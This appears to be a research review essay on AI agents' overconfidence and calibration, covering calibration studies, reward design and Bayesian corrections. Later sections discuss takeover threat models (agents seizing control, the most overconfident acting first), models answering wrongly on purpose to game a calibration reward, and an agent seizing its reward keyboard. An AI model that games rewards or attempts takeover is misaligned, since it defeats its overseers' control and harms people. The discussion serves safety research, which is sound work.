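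Longer tasks produce large gaps too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. One copy of a model wrote the solution. A second copy, which could not run tests, read the solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average prediction | Actual success |
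|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Every model was overconfident when judging solutions, whether its own or another model's, so the second copy's optimism about finished work probably doesn't come only from favouring its own model's solutions. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini preferred GPT's solutions to its own.

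In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked agents to predict their chance of success before starting a task. They used two collections of tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. The predictions of GLM-5.2, a large model, were 13 and 15 percentage points too high. The gaps were larger for two small models, at 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B and 38 and 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The study included only one large model, so it can't establish how overconfidence changes with size.

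Predictions of an agent's success don't reliably improve as it works on a task. Barkan and colleagues asked agents for a new estimate after every command on 500 software tasks, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues showed partial work to a separate copy of the model and found that confidence fell instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, which was 10 points below its actual success rate. But the estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting which runs would succeed.

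When failure carries a penalty, an overconfident agent can take on tasks it should decline. Barkan and colleagues offered agents a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for solving a programming task and charging $1 for failing. They chose tasks so that the agent could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The agents' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After seeing their failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned more. GPT-4.1 barely changed its choices and kept earning about nothing.

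### When the model picks the problems

One of the largest gaps between predicted and actual success comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. They later removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average predicted chance of success was 61.7 percent, but it settled only 9, or 10.3 percent.

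The optimizer's curse may explain part of this gap, because the model chose the problems using its own estimates. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and the model has a 10 percent chance of solving each. Its estimates contain random errors, so it gives 100 of the problems a 60 percent chance and the other 900 about 4 percent. Its average estimate over all the problems is correct. But if we ask it to list the problems it will probably solve, it lists those 100. Its estimates imply that it will solve 60 of them, and it solves about 10. The study therefore shows that the model's high estimates are far too high, but not that it overestimates its chances on problems in general.

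Even so, the estimates were useful for choosing among the problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with estimates of at least 75 percent, and 5 of the other 70.

A similar selection affects the results of *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), in which agents built models to forecast financial returns. When agents concluded that their model would beat a simple benchmark, they stated an average probability of 59 percent for Opus, 69 percent for Sol and 66 percent for Terra. Those models beat the benchmark 41, 48 and 35 percent of the time. Agents almost always drew this conclusion if their stated probability was at least 50 percent, and almost never if it was lower, so these figures also leave out their low estimates. The gaps that Barkan, Kaddour, Suvarna and their colleagues found are better evidence of general overconfidence, because their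 studies counted every task, whatever the agent predicted.

### Easy questions and different ways of asking

Overconfidence can disappear when the questions are easy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on reading values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1 percent of the time and stated an average confidence of 97.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated only 89.3 percent, so it was underconfident. This fits the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), which reports that small models are overconfident on all kinds of tasks and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 3 points.

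Predicting real events is harder. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on prediction-market questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. All five were overconfident, and when they stated more than 90 percent confidence, they were wrong 27 percent of the time on average. The models differed much more in calibration than in accuracy, which ranged from 64 to 69 percent. Calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so 0.395 is an average gap of about 40 percentage points.

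The wording of the request also affects how overconfident a model appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it answered in words, 27 percent when it could decline to answer, and 80 percent when it had to give a number. A gap measured with numerical ratings may therefore partly reflect how the model uses the scale.

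GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, among the newest models in these studies, already have stronger successors, whose gaps may be larger or smaller.

### Why maximization bias is an unlikely cause

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO gives each answer i a score called its advantage:

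Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/σ

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, m is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight answers are right, m is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

GRPO has no critic. The average m estimates how often the current policy succeeds, and its errors average zero. The algorithm never takes the highest of several learned values, and it doesn't bootstrap, because the reward for the finished answer applies to every part of it. GRPO therefore has no source of maximization bias.

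Some developers use a critic with language models, as in the older algorithm PPO. PPO's critic estimates the average return of the current policy, so its targets don't contain a maximum over actions. Overestimation could still arise if the policy drifted towards situations that the critic overrates, as the actor does in DDPG. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared PPO with two algorithms that have no critic. But the PPO agent never learned to write its confidence in the required format, so we can't learn anything about overestimation from the comparison. Companies also publish little about how they train their strongest models, and they may rely more on critics.

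Selection can also inflate expectations after training. An agent may write many solutions, score them with a learned judge and submit the one with the highest score. Suvarna and colleagues describe a case in which Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts at a task successful, although only one was. An agent that relied on the highest of those scores would expect too much. But selection can't explain why agents are overconfident before they have written any solutions.

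### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

A simpler explanation is that the reward never depends on whether the model admits doubt. Suppose it has a 22 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If it answers, its expected reward is 0.22, and if it says it doesn't know, its reward is 0. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that such a reward encourages guessing.

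A model can guess without claiming to be sure, however. If it must state a confidence along with its answer, its expected reward is 0.22 whether it writes 22 percent or 99 percent. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classifies rewards by how they treat stated confidence, and a reward for correctness alone is neutral between all levels. Such a reward gives the model no reason to inflate its confidence or to lower a number that is already inflated, so something else must push the number up.

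Ma and colleagues suggest that training causes overconfidence by concentrating the model's probability on a single answer. A language model assigns a probability to everything it might write, and researchers can use the probability of its answer as another measure of confidence. Training for correctness shifts probability towards answers that earned a reward. A model that is nearly certain to write a particular answer to its training questions may be nearly certain to write a similar answer to a new question where that answer is wrong.

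Reinforcement learning that rewards correct responses may lead a policy to put all its probability on one of them, but the reward doesn't require this. A policy that splits its probability between two correct responses earns the same reward. One paper claims to prove that the most accurate policy must put all its probability on one correct response, but its proof shows only that such a policy is among the best.

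Reports on recent models are consistent with overconfidence. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how well models avoid wrong answers by admitting ignorance. Neither report traces these results to a reward, so the reports don't show that training caused them.

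### Before and after training

Ma and colleagues tested the effect by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives averages over five sets of test problems. "Excess confidence" counts only the confidence levels at which the model's accuracy was lower than its confidence. "Ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

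| Measure | Answer probability: before | After | Stated confidence: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Excess confidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Ranking | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

They conclude that the training makes overconfidence worse, and cite the rise in excess confidence from 0.312 to 0.362. That rise is in the model's answer probabilities. Its stated confidence became less excessive, because accuracy rose by 11 points and the statements rose by less. Overall calibration error also fell on both measures. (By the formula that Ma and colleagues print, excess confidence could never exceed the overall error. Since it does here, they probably averaged it over the overconfident answers alone.)

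The ranking clearly got worse. After training, the model's stated confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. So the experiment supports the view that rewarding correctness makes confidence less informative, but it doesn't show that the model's statements became more exaggerated. The evidence elsewhere may be stronger, since *Position* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

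### Overconfidence without reinforcement learning

Qwen3-8B was already overconfident before Ma and colleagues trained it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B and two other reasoning models, without training them further. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5 percent of their answers, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too.

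The developers of these models had already trained them all, possibly with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the result what a model is like before any reinforcement learning. Other evidence suggests that overconfidence can arise without it. Tan and colleagues cite studies that found overconfidence in pretrained language models, and Khaitan and colleagues note that it was already known in earlier neural networks. Those networks included classifiers, which learn from labelled examples rather than rewards.

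If training for correct answers were the main cause, we would also expect reasoning models, which usually get more of this training, to be clearly more overconfident than other models. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models predicted their own success about as well as other models, or worse. This is weak evidence either way, because the models differ in much more than their training rewards.

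The most plausible account is that models learn early to state high confidence, and that a reward for correctness alone doesn't change the habit. One guess is that the habit comes from human writing, which rarely attaches a low probability to an answer. The rest of the account is easier to test, because it implies that a reward that depends on stated confidence should reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy.

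### Rewarding honest probabilities

The Brier score is a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If a model states a probability c, its penalty is (c − 1)² when it succeeds and c² when it fails. With a true success rate of p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The model's stated confidence c doesn't affect the left-hand term, and the right-hand term is zero only if c equals p. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model states its true chance of success, and rewards with this property are called proper scoring rules. An agent that succeeds 22 percent of the time has an average penalty of 0.17 + 0.55² = 0.47 if it states 77 percent, but only 0.17 if it states 22 percent. In the study of open conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's average penalty was 0.351. It would have been 0.25 if the model had stated 50 percent every time.

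The Brier score is not safe as the only reward. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 pays no penalty at all, so it does better than an honest model that tries and succeeds 22 percent of the time. Puri and colleagues describe a reward called RLCR, from earlier work by several of the same researchers, which adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

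Here "correct" is 1 or 0. An attempt with a 22 percent chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 22 percent now earns 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05 on average, which beats the 0 for a deliberate error. The same attempt with a stated confidence of 77 percent earns −0.25. In general, a model that states its true chance of being correct, p, earns p² on average, so accuracy and honest confidence both raise its reward.

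Tan and colleagues prove that combining the two parts of the reward is safe only if the Brier penalty's weight is at most 1. If the designer triples the penalty, an honest attempt with a 22 percent chance of being right earns 0.22 − 0.51 = −0.29 on average, and a deliberate error again earns more. When the researchers trained models with unsafe rewards, some learned to answer selected questions wrongly so that they could correctly predict their own failure.

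### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration conflict during training. They assume that a model's more confident answers are also more often correct. An update that makes correct answers more likely then raises average confidence too, when an overconfident model's confidence should fall. However, their derivation holds fixed the accuracy against which they compare confidence. If an update raises confidence from 90 to 92 percent and accuracy from 40 to 45 percent, the gap narrows from 50 to 47 points.

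RLCR did reduce accuracy in some tests. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, excess confidence was 0.214 with RLCR and 0.510 with GRPO, but accuracy was 32.8 percent with RLCR and 40.0 percent with GRPO. The loss was much smaller over all five sets of problems. RLCR averaged 56.5 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for GRPO when the model also had to state its confidence and 60.4 percent when it didn't. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from asking the model to state its confidence.

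Puri and colleagues found that using RLCR instead of a reward for correctness alone did not consistently reduce accuracy. Accuracy rose from 50 to 55 percent on medical diagnosis, but fell from 19 to 17 percent on questions with missing information and from 29 to 27 percent on programming.

Tan and colleagues' proof and Ma and colleagues' argument are compatible. The proof shows that, for a suitable reward, the behaviour that earns the most reward is both accurate and honest, while the argument is about the steps training takes towards that behaviour when the same network weights produce both the answer and the confidence. Tan and colleagues allow that a trade-off may be necessary if a model has limited capacity or is hard to train.

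To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues apply the correctness reward only to the model's reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence number at the end. This gave an average accuracy of 60.8 percent and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 57.3 percent and 0.258 when they applied the rewards together.

Tan and colleagues object that the calibration part of this method is not a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the group's success rate with the correctness of the individual answer. If the success rate is 22 percent and the two are weighted equally, the target is 0.61 for a right answer and 0.11 for a wrong one. Because most of its answers are wrong, a model that can't tell which are right minimizes its average penalty by always stating 11 percent, half its true success rate. The method worked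 well in practice, but its reward can favour underconfidence on hard questions.

Another obstacle is that a model learns only from the confidence levels it states. If it writes 95 percent in 98 of every 100 answers, then in 85 percent of groups of eight answers it never writes anything else, and training can't discover from those groups that a lower number would have been penalised less. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from each number weakens in proportion as the model states it less often. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The model also still lowered its confidence too little on hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on one set of problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

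Their remedy is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed about the same. The result supports the view that much of the problem comes from habits the model has before this training starts.

### Training agents to predict failure

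Correcting an agent's average prediction of success is easier than teaching it to predict which attempts will fail. When Kaddour and colleagues told the copy of GPT-5.2-Codex that reviewed solutions to look for bugs, its predictions fell by about as much for correct solutions as for faulty ones. Rescaling its original predictions to match the recorded outcomes worked better, with a calibration error of 0.01 instead of 0.30. But rescaling leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so it doesn't help pick out the faulty solutions.

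Hathidara tried to teach agents this skill. At every step of a task, the agent chose an action and stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. After several attempts at the same task, a Brier reward compared all the stated chances in each attempt with its outcome. The main agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and practised household tasks in a text-based simulation. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

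Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts in three environments, including a simulated online shop. The chance that the agents stated higher confidence at a step from a successful attempt than at a step from a failed one rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. But in two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output distinguished the two at least as well. Long-running attempts are more likely to fail, and an agent can learn this without identifying what went wrong.

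To rule out that shortcut, Hathidara looked at the first few steps of the household tasks, where the step number carries almost no information. The trained agents' rankings also improved there, by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to use the right format. Each result comes from a single training run. Most of the improvement came from recognizing, often from the first step, which tasks the agent was likely to fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained much harder.

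## Would a more capable agent notice its optimism and correct it?

Today's agents need special training to predict their own failures. A more capable agent might correct itself, because it could see from its own record that it expects too much. Suppose it gives itself a 75 percent chance of success on each of 20 tasks and completes only 7. If 75 percent were right, it would complete 7 or fewer only about once in 5,000 such sets. The agent could then lower its estimate for similar tasks to 35 percent.

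This adjustment takes almost no extra work. The agent doesn't have to get better at the tasks, and if it reasons in writing, it can lower each estimate as it goes. Kaddour and colleagues made the same adjustment from outside by rescaling a model's predictions, which removed nearly all of its calibration error.

An agent able to cause a worldwide catastrophe would probably have corrected a fault as obvious as excessive optimism. To cause one, it would have to succeed at a long series of hard tasks, such as researching how to build a more powerful successor. Research requires choosing which ideas to pursue, and an agent that overrated all of them would waste most of its effort. It would be strange if an agent that learns from its other mistakes never learned from this one.

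This argument is about general overconfidence, where an agent overrates its chances on every kind of task. It is weaker when the agent is overconfident only on tasks whose results it rarely sees. The agent also has to correct the estimates it uses to choose actions. Lowering a stated probability from 75 to 35 percent won't change its behavior if it still chooses actions using a separate value network whose estimates are too high.

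### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

The Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for the optimizer's curse makes the case for correction precise. It combines each estimate with a prior, which describes what options of this kind are usually worth. Suppose true values are normally distributed around m with variance s², and each estimate x contains an independent normal error with variance e². The corrected estimate is

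m + (x − m) × s²/(s² + e²)

If m is 0 and both variances are 1, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 1. Errors cause half of the variation among the estimates, so on average half of any estimate's distance from m is error.

With three such options, the highest estimate averages 1.20, but the option it belongs to is worth only 0.60 on average. An agent that uses its raw estimates therefore overestimates its chosen option by 0.60 on average, and halving the estimates removes this bias.

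The correction works because, when the prior and error variance are correct, the corrected estimate is the option's average true value given all the estimates the agent has seen. The agent chooses using only those estimates, so its choice adds no information about the errors. On average, the chosen option's true value therefore matches its corrected estimate, however many options the agent compares.

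In this example, both agents pick the same option and earn the same reward. The correction changes behaviour when the agent can also choose a reward of known value. If a sure reward of 1.5 is available, the uncorrected agent turns it down for an option worth 1 on average, which it estimates at 2.

It also changes behaviour when some estimates are more accurate than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes five actions worth 10 each, estimated with a standard deviation of 2, and five actions worth −20 each, estimated with a standard deviation of 100. Picking the highest estimate leads to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. Suppose the highest estimates in the two groups are 12 and 80. Adjusting them with a prior that has the same mean and standard deviation as the ten true values, −5 and 15, gives 11.7 and −3.1, so the agent picks a good action.

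But the agent has to get the prior and the error variance from somewhere. Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can learn about a whole group of options from the estimates for all of them. In the example with three options, the agent could estimate many more such options and find that the estimates have a variance of 2. This variance is the sum of s² and e², and the agent can't tell from it alone how much is error. If the agent attributes only 0.25 to error, it shrinks an estimate of 2 to 1.75 instead of 1. An overconfident agent is likely to make this mistake because it thinks its estimates are more accurate than they are.

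Arbital adds that a wide search will tend to find the options for which the assumed prior or error variance is most wrong. Comparing estimates with outcomes would reveal such mistakes, but only for the kinds of options the agent has already tried.

### Where the record runs out

Rare disasters are hard to learn about from experience. Suppose a procedure gains 1 each time it works and loses 500 when it fails. The agent puts the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000, so it values each use at about 0.5. If the real chance is 1 in 100, each use loses about 4 on average. Fifty uses probably won't reveal the mistake, because there is a 61 percent chance that all fifty succeed. The agent would need 299 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If a failure is irreversible, the agent may have no chance to correct its estimate after the first one.

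An agent has no record of how a new kind of action turns out, so it has to rely on its experience with other actions. Its errors can then persist because nothing it observes contradicts them, as with an agent trained on fixed data.

An agent can be overconfident about some tasks even when its long-term record looks accurate. Suppose it states a 70 percent chance of success on every task, but succeeds on 90 percent of familiar tasks and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. If it does equally many of each, it looks perfectly calibrated overall. It will find the problem only if it checks the two groups separately. Other errors last because checking the outcomes takes a lot of time or resources, or because the subject seemed unimportant at first.

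One reply is that an agent good at research must be able to generalize from little data, so after overrating itself on many kinds of tasks, it should suspect that it is overrating itself on a new kind too. The agent can infer from this which way to adjust its estimates, but not how far. If its estimates were 40 points too high on programming tasks, they might be 5 or 60 points too high when it judges the safety of a new technology.

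### Acting before calibration is good

A system might also cause great harm before it has learned to correct itself. The first systems capable of great harm may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, including learning from a few mistakes. People take on dangerous projects while overestimating their chances of success. Many succeed at difficult things without being well calibrated, because calibration is only one of many useful skills.

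Overconfidence is a particular concern when developers are deciding whether to build a more powerful successor. They may ask an existing system whether the new one will be safe, and an overconfident system could say yes without having bad goals. A search for deception might find nothing, because the system would believe its answer. If a better calibrated system asked for more time, a company in a hurry might ignore it or retrain it until it agreed to continue.

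However, overconfidence makes an agent less effective. More of its plans will fail, and early failures could warn people before a more capable system makes the same mistake. But an early failure could also do serious damage. Another objection is that fixing the first dangerous systems achieves little if more capable ones with different weaknesses soon follow. This objection is weaker if the first systems help design and check the later ones, because their mistakes could then carry over.

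A mature agent that gets plenty of feedback seems likely to correct its own optimism, but an earlier system seems much less likely to do so when its developers ask it about something nobody has done before.

### The most overconfident agent acts first

Good average calibration may not prevent a reckless attempt if there are many agents. Suppose 20 agents each want to seize control of the world, and each has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. Each will try only if it believes its chance is at least 50 percent. If each independently has a 5 percent chance of overrating itself that much, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one tries. With 5 agents the chance is 23 percent, and with 100 it is over 99 percent.

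The optimizer's curse applies to selection among agents as well as among actions. Even if most agents judge their chances of taking over well, the first to try is likely to have overestimated its own. If capabilities grow gradually, some agent may believe it can take over when none can yet.

Conflict with humanity is also hard to practise, so an agent could be well calibrated on everything it has tried and still misjudge its chances in such a conflict. Competition adds pressure to act early. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of success now and would have a 90 percent chance later, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival acts first. Waiting gives it an 18 percent chance overall, slightly worse than acting now. A failed early attempt would therefore not prove that the agent was overconfident.

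The argument assumes that several agents have similar abilities, that some of them want control, and that their estimates differ. Each assumption can fail. Agents that misjudge their chances may lose money or perform badly in training, so developers may replace them before they do much harm. Differences in goals or risk tolerance may matter more than differences in estimates.

The agents may also share their errors, especially if they are copies of one model. If all 20 made the same estimate, the chance of an attempt would fall from 64 to 5 percent, but all 20 would join any attempt. A serious misjudgement may also be more likely when an agent builds a successor than when it tries to take over. No experiment shows how large the selection effect would be.

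### Evidence from forecasting contests

Forecasting contests test how well AI systems judge uncertain events. In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

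The bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had trailed by 20.03 points. The bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions, which are the most similar to asking whether a plan will work, and better on numerical questions, but there were few questions of either type.

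*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the result is also consistent with either side leading by a few points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus contest that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI probably now matches superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on that benchmark.

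These results strongly suggest that AI systems can learn to give sensible probabilities. But the scores also depend on how well a system finds good information, so they don't measure calibration alone. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that the agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

This skill may not carry over to judging one's own work. Hindustan Times describes how developers can rerun a bot on old questions, give it only the information available at the time, and see which changes improve its forecasts. An agent about to do something new has no known outcomes to test its forecasts against. Some of the caution also comes from people, since Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe how each outcome could happen and to give extra weight to things staying as they are.

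Combining forecasts from several bots also helps. In spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. But an agent judging its own plan may have no independent forecasts to combine. It has probably also chosen the plan because it looked good, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse, whereas bots in a contest answer questions that other people chose.

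In 2026, researchers found that agents were overconfident when judging their own software and mathematics, which suggests that the skill doesn't transfer automatically. But those studies used different systems and tasks, so the comparison is indirect. A better test would ask the same system to forecast outside events and its own success, both on tasks it chose and on tasks it was assigned.

### An agent that assumes the worst

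Instead of waiting for outcomes to correct its optimism, an agent could be deliberately cautious about anything new. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent of this kind. It has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions on its behalf. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

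1. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a threshold β.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected return that any of these models predicts.
3. It selects the policy whose lowest predicted return is highest.
4. It randomly draws one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If this beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

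Returns here range from 0 to 1. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar action is worth 0.5 in all three, while a new one is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The new action is worth 0.78 on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two models, where the new action is worth at least 0.8, so it also prefers the new action. With β at 0.95, it keeps all three models and prefers the familiar action, because the new action's worst case is now 0.

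The main guarantee is about events that have never happened. For any such event E, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the starting probability of a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so experience gives no evidence against it. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the model. Any action that causes E then has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent avoids it or lets the mentor decide.

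The agent can therefore avoid a disaster without first experiencing it or having its designers describe it in advance. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999, and a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period, which could raise the probability of the true model and therefore w.

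They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time.

The proofs assume that the agent's set of models includes the true world and that its set of possible mentors includes the real one. They also assume that every actual reward exceeds some positive minimum and that the models can compute whether the event E has happened. Ruling out a disaster also requires trusting the mentor not to cause it. The guarantee doesn't cover events that have happened before, and the same caution can block beneficial new events.

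The agent needs so much computation that it is practical only with very simple sets of models, and the performance results don't show how long it takes to match the mentor. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes his attempts at a practical version as tricky. He expects a pessimistic agent could outperform people, but he would prefer developers to use imitation learning, which trains a system to act as a human would.

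### When the goal is wrong

An agent can predict outcomes perfectly and still do harm if it has the wrong goal. Suppose developers reward an agent for each line of code it writes. It predicts that it will write 10,000 lines and does so, but the program is no better. The agent isn't overconfident, because it got what it expected. The mistake is in the reward, which the developers meant as a measure of useful work.

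Goodhart's curse, a term coined by Yudkowsky, covers both kinds of error. It combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Arbital writes V for what people really value and U for the agent's current estimate of its goal. An agent that searches hard for a high U tends to find options where U is higher than V.

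Arbital separates the two errors by adding T, the formal target the designers gave the agent. Suppose an option has a U of 10, a T of 8 and a V of 3. The agent overrates the option by 2 relative to T, and learning tends to remove this error. The remaining gap of 5 between T and V comes from the designers' choice of target, and the agent has no reason to correct it.

Learning can even make the second error more dangerous, because more accurate beliefs can remove an agent's caution. In Arbital's example, designers define an AI's target in terms of human brains but get the definition slightly wrong. At first the AI is unsure what the target requires, so it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain in great detail and concludes, correctly according to the definition, that it should feed people heroin, so it no longer treats their objections as evidence about its target.

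Choosing the option with the highest U doesn't always lead to a bad result. If U and V are positively correlated and jointly normal, that option also has the highest expected V. Arbital credits this observation to Scott Garrabrant. For example, the option estimated at 2 and worth 1 on average disappoints the agent but may still be the best one available. Arbital leaves open exactly when the curse applies.

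Pessimism might also protect against some wrong goals. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operators enter its rewards on a keyboard. In one of the agent's models, reward depends on what someone types, and in another it depends on whether the operators are satisfied. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both models and avoids seizing the keyboard, because the second model predicts little reward for doing so. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument. It depends on the agent having a model close to what people want and keeping that model as it learns, which is what fails in the brain scan example.
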